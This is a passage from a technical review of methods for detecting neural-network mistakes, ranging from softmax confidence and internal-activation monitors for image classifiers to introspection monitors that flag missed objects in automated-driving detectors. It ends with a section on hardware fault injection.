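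The results were similar for ConfidNet, a small network that reads a classifier's last hidden layer and estimates how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. Its original publication reported a better AUROC for ConfidNet than for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random neurons switched off and averages the softmax outputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reproduced that advantage on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower on both collections (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100), which means that, averaged over all thresholds, a user would have met fewer undetected mistakes with dropout.

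AURC can mislead in the other direction. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) point out that a more accurate classifier gets a lower (better) AURC even if its confidence scores rank mistakes no better than before. They therefore prefer AUROC and keep the classifier fixed wherever they can. AURC is the better measure for choosing between complete systems, since it counts the mistakes that get through. Either measure works for choosing a monitor to add to a finished network, because the network makes the same mistakes whichever monitor is used.

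A third figure, the excess AURC, is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. In the example, a perfect ranking of the original network's answers would put both mistakes last and have an AURC of 0.13, so the excess is about 0.07.

### The benchmarks of 2022

Jaeger and colleagues argued that several research fields were trying to detect classifier failures, but each tested its methods differently and seldom compared them with those of the other fields. Their study, FD-Shifts, ran the same tests on all the methods it covered. Some methods used only the softmax output or the logits, and some averaged many runs with dropout. Others used signals from inside the network or changed its training, including ConfidNet, two techniques that train a classifier to indicate uncertainty, and the Mahalanobis distance described in the previous section.

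They used six image collections, including camera-trap photographs of animals, tissue samples and house numbers, and varied how the test images differed from the training images. A classifier that tells apes from bears might receive an ordinary photograph, a blurred one, an ape of a breed missing from its training, or something that is neither ape nor bear, such as a meerkat or a house number. The first three have a correct answer, but the last does not, so the classifier is wrong whichever answer it gives.

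None of the methods beat softmax across this range. Either plain MSP or its dropout average was best or close to best everywhere except on images of new classes. ConfidNet did worse than MSP on the camera-trap photographs (an AURC of 0.143 against 0.062). With a network trained on house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance was better than MSP at rejecting CIFAR-10 photographs (0.049 against 0.053) but worse at finding misread house numbers (0.0052 against 0.0040).

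Jaeger and colleagues also found that many comparisons had accidentally put softmax at a disadvantage. In a large network, the highest logit is often so far ahead that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. Predictions that round to 1 can't be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) trained on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. Calculating the same probabilities with 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. That is a larger gain than most new monitors offer, and some published improvements over softmax may be partly due to the rounding.

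The medical benchmark supports the same conclusion in a narrower setting. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores, including softmax, on six collections of medical images, from microscope pictures of kidney cells to photographs of the retina. They looked for mistakes on images similar to those the networks had learned from, because most images in a clinic will be similar too. No score consistently beat softmax, and repeating most of the tests with two other network designs didn't change the result.

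One of the scores, TrustScore, compares an image's distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one of any other class. It worked well on some collections but badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays. In both, the classes overlapped more in the hidden layer, so closeness to one class was weak evidence that an image didn't belong to another.

Softmax performed best in these comparisons but was not good enough to rely on. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every collection, but Bernhardt and colleagues found that at a false alarm rate of 20% it still missed a very high share of errors on most of them.

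They also showed why correcting a network's overconfidence may not help detect mistakes. In a simulation, they replaced every confidence *p* with 0.9 + 0.1*p*, which raised them all to at least 90%. The AUROC stayed at 0.82 because the predictions were still in the same order. A monitor can work as long as mistakes have lower confidence than correct answers, since its threshold can be adjusted to the new values.

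### Unfamiliar inputs and mistakes

The Mahalanobis method was developed to detect unfamiliar inputs, which fits its result on house numbers. A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still miss most mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian-detection network receives 900 summer images like those in its training data and gets 45 wrong, then receives 100 winter images and gets 20 wrong. A monitor that flags every winter image and no summer images has an AUROC of 1 at detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, it catches only 20 of the 65 mistakes and raises 80 false alarms, so its AUROC at detecting mistakes is 0.61.

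Standard tests of out-of-distribution detection do not show whether internal signals detect mistakes better than the network's own confidence. They label each image by its source and, as Jaeger and colleagues note, give a monitor credit for accepting a familiar image even if the network misclassified it. Many papers use these tests even though their stated purpose is to detect wrong predictions.

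Liu, Dong and colleagues found the same gap in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026). They trained networks to recognise human actions from video combined with optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. They compared MSP with two scores popular for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the highest logit and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Both were worse than MSP at detecting mistakes on three of the four datasets. On the largest dataset, MSP had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.813 for the highest logit and 0.801 for the energy score.

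This qualifies Aigrain and Detyniecki's argument for using logits. Softmax discards the logits' overall level, which helps detect noise and images of the wrong kind, but the gaps between logits seem to matter more for detecting ordinary mistakes. For example, a blurred photograph of an ape may produce low logits and still be easy to distinguish from a bear.

Liu and colleagues also warn against a training technique called outlier exposure, in which developers show a network unrelated images and train it to give them low confidence scores. This helps with unfamiliar inputs, but it also makes the scores for familiar inputs more similar to each other, so mistakes are harder to tell from correct answers.

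### What distance adds to confidence

Shin and Kim wanted to know why distances in a hidden layer contribute so little. They built many versions of a distance score for a vision transformer, varying how they measured distance, which directions they kept, and whether they compared an image with the whole training set or only with the network's chosen class. Comparing with the chosen class improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP.

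Their explanation is that training separates the classes in the last hidden layer along the directions the final layer uses to compute the logits. An image that lies between two classes along those directions gets similar logits for both, so its MSP is already low. A distance dominated by the same directions therefore mostly duplicates the information in MSP.

Their detector, CANARY, removes these directions before measuring distances. It uses principal component analysis to find the 512 directions along which the activations of all correctly classified training images vary most. In a layer of 768 neurons, this leaves 256 directions, and the part of an image's activations that lies in them is its residual. CANARY measures the distance from a new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the residuals of the training images of the predicted class.

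The next step puts this distance and MSP on a common scale, using labelled validation images that the network classified correctly. The score *s*ᵣ is the share of those images whose residual is farther from its neighbours than the new image's. The score *s*ₘ is the share whose MSP is no higher than the new image's. Low values are suspicious in both cases. CANARY then combines them:

*S* = *w* ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*ᵣ

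The weight *w* is the value that gives the best AUROC on the validation images. It was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks, so MSP always gets most of the weight.

Suppose the network labels the half-hidden pedestrian as a traffic cone, with *w* at 0.9 and *s*ₘ at 0.4, so that 40% of correct answers have no more confidence than this one. If the residual is ordinary, with *s*ᵣ at 0.5, *S* is −0.89. If only 1% of correctly labelled images have a stranger residual (*s*ᵣ = 0.01), *S* falls to −1.29. An image with an ordinary residual would need an *s*ₘ of about 0.26 to get the same score. The strange residual lowers the image's rank somewhat, but a very confident mistake would probably still pass.

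Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks under 77 conditions each. By excess AURC it matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 cases, and the three losses were tiny. That is a strong record for reliability, although 75 of each network's 77 conditions were artificial corruptions of ImageNet photographs and so were not independent tests. The gains were often tiny too:

| Network | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of CANARY | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance alone |
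|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.4231 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.8070 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.7756 |

The last column shows how unpredictable a distance can be without MSP to anchor it. On ViT-B/16 it was worse than guessing.

CANARY helps most where MSP is weakest. To check that this did not depend on the network's design, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. On ordinary images, MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 in one and 0.865 in the other. Under the shifted conditions, CANARY added 0.08 percentage points to the first and 0.42 to the second. An engineer can therefore use ordinary test images to estimate CANARY's likely benefit before building it. CANARY cannot catch a mistake whose residual is typical of the wrong class, so it would miss the crouching road worker whose activations match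 those of a cone.

Combining signals carelessly can make mistake detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and compared five ways of finding its 708 mistakes among 10,000 test images. The distance score measured how far an image's activations were from the average for the predicted class. Entropy, another measure of confidence, is high when softmax spreads the probability over several classes. Gogulapati combined the signals with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each signal a weight.

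| Score | AUROC | AURC | Mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0086 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 48 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 34 |

Adding distance quadrupled the mistakes among the answers that the system ranked as most reliable. Gogulapati's untested explanation is that thousands of correct answers have almost the same very high confidence, so even a little noise from the distance score changes their order. Logistic regression is also fitted to estimate the probability of error accurately rather than to rank answers well. CANARY partly avoids both problems because it chooses its weight by AUROC and can rely almost entirely on MSP.

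The three-signal combination fell further behind entropy when labelled data were scarce. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, and allowed a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on that rate met the target. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy threshold accepted 85% of the test images and the combination's threshold accepted 81%. With 250, the entropy threshold still accepted 71%, but no threshold for the combination met the target. The experiment covered one training run, one collection of images and a simple distance measure, with no distribution shift, so it doesn't rule out better combinations.

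### Answers without a confidence of their own

Internal signals did much better in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026). VGGT is a network that uses photographs of a scene to estimate its three-dimensional shape and the position and direction of the cameras. It gives a confidence for the depth of each pixel but none for its most important output, the camera estimates. These were badly wrong for 35% of 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs.

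Srinivasan and Nordström averaged the activations in a late layer of VGGT and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these averages, to predict whether the answer is a failure. They tested the probe only on scene categories left out of its training. Its AUROC was 0.935, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's best confidence measure. Because the probe had learned from labelled failures, they also used the same labels to train a classifier on all of VGGT's outputs. This classifier reached only 0.777, so the probe's additional information must come from the hidden layers.

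They also divided the pairs into quarters by VGGT's confidence and measured how well each score ranked the failures within a quarter.

| Quarter of the pairs, by VGGT's confidence | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Third | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Highest | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Confidence necessarily does poorly within a narrow band of confidence, so the first column slightly understates its performance. The second column matters more because it shows that the probe detects something that confidence misses. Over all the pairs, the AURC was 0.096 for the probe, 0.154 for confidence and 0.070 for a perfect ranking. A system that kept only the half of the pairs ranked most reliable would be wrong on 3.8% of them using the probe and 12.4% using confidence.

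The information appears quite suddenly in the layers that compare the two photographs. Probes on the first ten blocks of these layers did little better than probes on the layers that process each photograph separately, but the AUROC rose from 0.69 at the eleventh block to 0.93 at the fifteenth. A monitor that read only the earlier layers would have missed this information.

The probe also depends on the kind of failure it has learned. Without retraining, it detected when VGGT misjudged which way a camera faced in photographs of landmarks, with an AUROC of 0.975 against 0.906 for confidence, though there were only 22 such failures. Indoors, most of VGGT's errors occurred because the two cameras were so close together that it misjudged the direction from one to the other. The probe scored 0.442 on the indoor pairs, worse than chance, while a new probe trained on such pairs scored 0.910. The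 hidden layers therefore contained a signal of these errors too, but the first probe had not learned to detect it. With four or more photographs of the same scene, failures became rare and the probe had no clear advantage over confidence.

### A weak rival

A monitor can also appear to beat confidence because the comparison was poor. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) treats the activations in successive layers as signals, like sound recordings, and splits them into frequencies. A second network uses these frequencies and some simpler statistics to predict whether the classifier is wrong. Its AUROC averaged 79.0 ± 25.3% over three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The three runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one did no better than chance.

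MSP scored only 50.5% in the same experiment, well below the spectral detector's average, but it normally does very well on networks like the one tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy. Gogulapati measured an MSP score of 92.3% on such a network with 92.9% accuracy, and Jaeger and colleagues measured 93.7% on one with 94.4%. All seven rival methods in Arunan's comparison scored between 33% and 56%, which suggests a problem with the test rather than with any one method. Against an MSP score of 92 or 93%, the spectral detector would win in its best run but lose clearly on average.

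There are other reasons to doubt Arunan's results. The central idea is that frequencies change more from layer to layer when the network is making a mistake, but the measured difference was 1.9%, which by itself would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. Removing the main frequency component from the detector raised its score from 90.9% to 95.8%, and on a smaller network the whole method scored 51.9%. The mistakes used for training and testing both came from the validation set, so the best scores may also partly reflect memorization unless Arunan kept the two groups apart.

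### New hospitals and new weights

A monitor that works in development may not work where people use it. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks looked for 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Roughly half to two thirds of the findings they reported were false, depending on the network and the site.

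The internal signal was a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer. Doctors often see such maps beside a prediction, on the assumption that they will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues turned the map into a number by dividing the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. A value of 1 means the heat is spread evenly.

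The first error detector used the network's confidence and how well its answers agreed on an image and its mirror image. Adding the heat map score did not raise the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUROC for one network by 0.023. At the original hospital, reported findings with more heat on the chest were slightly more likely to be false, so the detector had learned to rate such findings as more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be true.

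Part of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings rather than a change in how the network works, but the effect on a monitor is the same. Even after Chapagai and colleagues retrained the detector with labelled images from each new site, the heat maps didn't help identify false findings. They helped somewhat with findings the networks had missed, improving the AUROC by up to 0.05 at Stanford.

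Confidence was the best signal overall but still a poor one, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69 for reported findings. Keeping only the more confident half of one network's reports in Hanoi reduced the share of false reports from 57% to 42%.

Changing the network can affect a monitor's performance as much as changing the hospital. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and saved a copy of each after every ten passes through the training data. They then used three monitors, including MSP, to separate CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. Among copies whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by as much as 10% on photographs from ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. The training results did not indicate which copies the monitors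 would work well on.

The variation also affected MSP, which has no settings that could have been wrong for a particular copy. Some of the variation reflects differences between the four designs, and the study measured detection of unfamiliar inputs, not mistakes. It also compared stages of the same training runs, whereas a full retraining starts from new random weights and could plausibly cause as much variation or more. A developer who updates a network to gain a fraction of a percent in accuracy should therefore test its monitor again rather than rely on the old figures.

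### When an internal signal helps

An engineer deciding whether to look inside a network should first measure how well MSP, computed in 64-bit precision, detects the network's real mistakes. If its AUROC is already above 0.9, as on CIFAR-10, internal signals can add little and could worsen a good ranking. They are most likely to help with outputs for which the network gives no confidence, or gives one trained for a different purpose, like VGGT's confidence in a pixel's depth.

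An internal signal may find many mistakes and still add nothing to MSP, so the engineer needs to combine the two and check whether fewer mistakes get through than with MSP alone, at the coverage the system will use. This test requires labelled mistakes of the kind expected in service, preferably from the place where the system will run. The VGGT study had about 315 labelled mistakes, which is unusually many.

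MSP is the sensible default for a network like SMIRK's, which classifies an object the radar has already found, and a residual like CANARY's is a possible small addition. But a network that has to find the objects itself gives no output for a pedestrian it overlooks, so there is no softmax probability to read.

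## Can introspection warn a vehicle that it has missed an object?

An object detector is a network that takes a whole camera image or laser scan and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. If it misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box for that person and therefore no score. In 2018 an automated Uber car failed to correctly detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle, and the pedestrian died. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman cite the crash in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* to show why perception errors matter.

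A monitor therefore has to judge the whole frame (one image or scan) and estimate whether the detector missed anything. The scores of the objects that the detector did find can be a poor guide. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) treated a frame as suspicious if its highest score was low. This method had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. They think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to have a high score.

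### Four families of monitor

The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues sorts monitors into four families. Confidence methods estimate how unsure the detector is, for example by comparing the boxes from repeated runs with dropout. A missed object has no score of its own, so one of these methods maps the areas where fog or glare could be hiding an object.

Performance methods train a second network to predict how well the detector would score on the current frame if someone had labelled it. The errors the second network can detect depend on which score it predicts.

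Inconsistency methods compare components that should agree, such as the left and right cameras, or the detector and a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame. If the tracker is following a cyclist whom the detector no longer reports, one of them is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe a version that needs only the detector and looks for objects that keep appearing and disappearing between frames. These checks can add little to the cost of the car because it often has the components already, but they can't reveal a pedestrian whom every component has missed from the start.

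Past-experience methods keep a record of the places or kinds of scene in which the detector has worked well. One robot made autonomous driving available only where the detector's record was good. This could suit a bus on a fixed route, until roadworks or bad weather make the record outdated.

Much of the recent work trains a monitor on the detector's activations. This work is closest to the performance family, but the monitor usually predicts only "error" or "no error" for each frame.

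### What counts as a missed object

To train such a monitor, researchers run the detector on recorded drives in which people have marked the objects, and match the detector's boxes to the marked ones, known as the ground truth. They usually measure a match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose the marked box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The pedestrian counts as found if a match requires an IoU of 0.5 and as missed if it requires 0.7, although the car would probably behave the same way in both cases.

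Some earlier monitors learned from an overall score instead. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2023) describes a camera monitor trained to separate correct frames from incorrect ones at a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.5. Average precision rates the detections of one class from 0 to 1, and mAP is the mean over the classes, here vehicles and people. If the detector finds every vehicle but only one of two pedestrians, with accurate boxes and no false detections, its average precision is 1 for vehicles and about 0.5 for people. The mAP is then about 0.75, so the frame counts as correct despite the missed pedestrian.

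The group dropped this rule for its laser-scan monitor. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) counts a frame as an error if the detector misses even one object. That closes the loophole, but it gives a missed parked car behind the vehicle the same weight as a missed child in front of it. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) criticized monitors that weight all errors equally, and added a spatial filter.

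*TRIM* counts only road users in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. This excludes a parked car behind the vehicle, but it also excludes a child 6 metres to the side who is about to run into the road. *TRIM* also matches detections to objects by distance instead of overlap, so an object counts as found if the detector reports one of the same class within 3 metres of its true centre. A pedestrian in the lane can therefore count as found even if the detector places them 2.5 metres away on the pavement.

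AUROC figures from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare. The 2024 laser-scan study and *TRIM* both monitored the CenterPoint detector on the NuScenes collection of drives. The 2024 study required an IoU above 0.7 and counted objects all around the car. Its best monitor had an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.704 for the best in *TRIM*. Errors anywhere around the car may be easier to predict, because each additional object in the scene makes an error more likely, so a monitor can do well by recognising busy streets.

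But the studies also used different monitors. The best monitor in the 2024 study used full grids of activations, whereas *TRIM* reduces each grid to a few statistics. When Yatbaz and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024 on the detector's last backbone layer, the monitor using full grids had an AUROC of 0.892 and one using simple statistics had 0.732. This simplification, rather than the labels, could explain much of the gap between the studies.

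### Layer Feature Attention

A detector's backbone extracts features from an image before the detector produces any boxes. Many monitors use only the backbone's last layer. Keser and Knoll (2026) argue in *LFA* that this discards useful information, because early layers keep the fine detail needed for small or half-hidden objects, while late layers carry more information about the scene as a whole. Their monitor, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), learns how much weight to give each layer.

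LFA starts with a detector already trained on driving images and keeps its weights fixed. The detector's backbone has four stages, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Each channel is a grid of activations that shows where one feature appears in the image. LFA averages each grid to a single number, which gives one list of numbers per stage, and uses learned weights to convert the four lists to the same length. An attention module, like those in transformers, combines the lists into one summary, with weights that depend on the frame. A small network then classifies the summary as "error" or "no error".

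Keser and Knoll created the training labels by running the detector on images it had not been trained on. They counted a frame as an error if any object lacked a box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. They tested two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on two collections of driving images, KITTI from Germany and BDD100K, which is larger and more varied. The table compares LFA with a monitor that reads only the last stage.

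| Images and detector | AUROC: last stage | AUROC: LFA | Errors missed: last stage | Errors missed: LFA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6% | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33% | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4% | 3% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it missed more than three times as many errors at the chosen threshold. Keser and Knoll's figures suggest that errors were common in this test, although the paper attributes the result to DETR being so accurate on KITTI that few frames contain errors. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that the last-stage monitor's precision was about 96%. With that precision, a recall of 94% and an AUROC of only 0.89, roughly 60% or more of the frames must have contained errors.

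The difference may come from the monitors' thresholds. LFA's precision works out to about 98%, so its alarms were right slightly more often than the other monitor's, but it raised fewer of them. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms LFA would raise at a threshold low enough to match the other monitor's recall.

The 2023 camera monitor had the same problem in a more extreme form. One version had an AUROC of 0.84 on KITTI but missed 49% of the errors. Another missed only 1% because it flagged nearly everything, and its AUROC was 0.46.

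The learned weights also varied with the data. With Faster R-CNN, LFA gave half the weight to the second stage on KITTI and two thirds to the third stage on BDD100K. Giving all four stages equal weight on KITTI lowered the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.820 and raised the share of missed errors from 20% to 28%. Most of the AUROC improvement over using only the last stage therefore came from using several stages, and the attention module had a larger effect on the share of errors missed at the threshold.

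Keser and Knoll attribute some false alarms to missing labels in the ground truth. In two examples, the detector found distant vehicles and a bicycle that nobody had labelled, and LFA predicted an error. They suggest that LFA can reveal incomplete labels. The alarms were still false as warnings of a missed object, because the detector had found these objects.

### A comparison with a general vision model

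LFA can use only what the detector's backbone has computed. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) adds information from DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. Its monitor converts the detector's features and DINO's features into two lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. Training makes the angle small for images in which the detector finds every person and large for images in which it misses someone. Two unrelated lists of that length are almost always close to perpendicular, so the monitor should tend to give an alarm when an image is completely unlike those it was trained on.

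On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the new monitor had an AUROC of 0.929. Three methods designed to detect unfamiliar images, including nearest neighbours, scored between 0.525 and 0.543 on the same task. This fits the earlier results for classifiers, where unfamiliarity was a weak sign of ordinary mistakes. However, the comparison favours the new monitor because it was trained on labelled misses and the other three methods were not.

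At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Part of this increase may come from rejecting crowded images, where people are easier to miss, but a car has to handle crowded streets too. On unusual images, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe as a significant overhead.

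### TRIM

An object may become harder to detect over several frames before a detector misses it. For example, a pedestrian can gradually disappear behind a parked van, or a cyclist can move so far away that only a few laser pulses hit them. *TRIM* checks a short sequence of frames for signs of this. It monitors CenterPoint, which detects objects in scans from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

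For each channel, TRIM calculates five statistics over the whole grid of activations: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses two blocks of the backbone, with 128 and 256 channels, so it represents each frame with 5 × (128 + 256) = 1,920 numbers. TRIM scales each block's statistics to unit Euclidean length so that neither block dominates.

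It then takes the lists for the latest four frames, which span 1.5 seconds because NuScenes has two labelled frames per second. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at each point in a sequence, combines these lists and outputs the probability that the detector has missed something in the newest frame. The network uses only present and past frames, as it would have to in a moving car.

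Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 22,507 frames and compared it with an otherwise identical one that takes a single frame as input. Over three training runs, the extra frames raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 on average. At 95% recall, they lowered the false alarm rate from 0.818 to 0.759.

Adding the past frames did improve the AUROC on these scenes, but only slightly. The same monitor scored 0.736 on the validation scenes, so changing the scenes affected the AUROC more than adding the past frames did. Both versions were tested on the same 150 scenes, which makes the comparison fairer, but the reported margins of error cover only differences between training runs. Another set of scenes could give a smaller gain or none.

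The choice of layers mattered about as much as the extra frames. Adding a later part of the detector, which combines features after the backbone, lowered the AUROC to 0.692. In the 2024 study, early and middle layers also worked better than the last one for LiDAR. Laser scans are mostly empty space, and the finer grid of early layers may preserve traces of objects that return only a few points.

TRIM can also be used to try to predict errors before they happen. A version that included the later features had an AUROC of 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.687 for errors 1.5 seconds ahead, about the same as for the current frame. These scores may overstate how much advance warning TRIM gives, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses now will often still be missed half a second later. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that such persistent errors may explain part of the result.

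### One alarm in five

The test set has 6,019 frames, of which 918 are errors and 5,101 are not. At 95% recall, TRIM catches about 872 errors (0.95 × 918) and raises about 3,870 false alarms (0.759 × 5,101), so only about 18% of its alarms are correct. The table gives the same calculation for lower recalls.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Frames with an alarm |
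|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.239 | 459 | 459 | 1,220 | 27% | 28% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 734 | 184 | 2,560 | 22% | 55% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 826 | 92 | 3,270 | 20% | 68% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 872 | 46 | 3,870 | 18% | 79% |

Overall, 15% of frames contain an error. When TRIM is set to 95% recall, 18% of the frames that raise an alarm contain an error, compared with 3.6% of those that don't (about 46 of 1,275). At this setting, TRIM is better at picking out a minority of fairly safe frames than at identifying dangerous ones.

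The test drives last about 50 minutes in total, so the false alarms average 77 a minute. A real system would probably merge consecutive alarms into one, but the alarm would still be on for most of the journey. Setting recall at 99% doesn't help, because every version of the monitor then has a false alarm rate above 0.9.

### What a car can do about an alarm

The two standard responses to an alarm are to hand control to the driver or to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. Both are suited to rare alarms. A driver who has to take over several times a minute is in effect driving the car, and may well start to ignore the warnings, which Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue. If the car brakes at every alarm, it creates the hazard that SMIRK's designers called ghost braking.

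An alarm from LFA or TRIM also applies to the whole frame. It doesn't indicate which object the car has missed or where it is, so the car can't steer around the object. The car could slow down a little or leave more space, but at 95% recall it would do so almost all the time.

Ferreira and colleagues discuss several responses milder than an emergency stop. A car could switch to a simpler control program that doesn't depend on the network, although there is often no simpler way to recognise a pedestrian. It could use a backup sensor, or examine part of the scene with a high-resolution sensor that is too slow or uses too much energy to run all the time. If the car can identify the cause of the problem, it could clean up the image, for instance by removing fog or water drops, and run the detector again. A false alarm would then lead only to some extra computation or a short delay.

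Cars can also store suspicious frames for people to label later, so that developers can retrain the detector, though this doesn't help a car that is missing an object now. TRIM is accurate enough to be of some use for choosing these frames. At 50% recall, 27% of the stored frames would contain a missed object, compared with 15% of frames chosen at random, so people labelling the same number of frames would find nearly twice as many errors.

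Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as "a low-cost supervisory signal", not a stand-alone safety mechanism, and recommend combining it with other evidence. Calculating the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics processor, and running the temporal network takes only 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A weak signal can still help if it fails in different situations from the other evidence, such as a disagreement between the camera and the LiDAR, but Yatbaz and colleagues have not yet tested such a combination.

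Recorded drives can't show whether a monitor makes a car safer, because an alarm in a recording doesn't change what the car does next. Ferreira and colleagues describe tests that run the same scenarios in a simulator with and without the monitor. Engineers can then measure how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how often the monitor interrupts a car that was in no danger (the loss of availability).

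Another approach is to train a monitor to predict collisions, so a missed object should matter only if it makes a crash more likely. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) does this for a whole driving system in a simulator. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, its monitor improved recall by up to 37.8 percentage points, and the median warning time was between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can usually stop in that time on a dry road.

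## What happens when hardware faults are injected into a network?

The monitors described so far check for mistakes that a network makes on working hardware. A chip fault can also change the network's answer, but such faults are so rare that an ordinary test drive will probably never include one, so engineers inject them deliberately. Most injected faults don't change the answer, but the few that do can cause mistakes that the network would hardly ever make without a fault.

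### Transient and permanent faults

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) lists particle strikes, differences between transistors, and repeated heating and cooling among the causes of hardware faults. For example, a neutron from the atmosphere can hit a chip and flip a stored bit, or cause a brief spike of current that the chip then stores as a wrong value. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) says that faults become more common as transistors shrink and run at lower voltages.

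A transient fault passes without damaging the chip. If it corrupts an activation, it affects only the image being processed. If it flips a bit of a stored weight, the wrong weight affects every image until it is reloaded or corrected. A permanent fault, such as a memory cell that always reads as 1, lasts until the part is replaced, although such a cell has no effect while the correct bit is 1.

Many chips protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. ECC does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

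### One flipped bit

Networks often store numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *e*, and 23 fraction bits that form a number *f* between 0 and 1. For ordinary values, the stored number is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + *f*)

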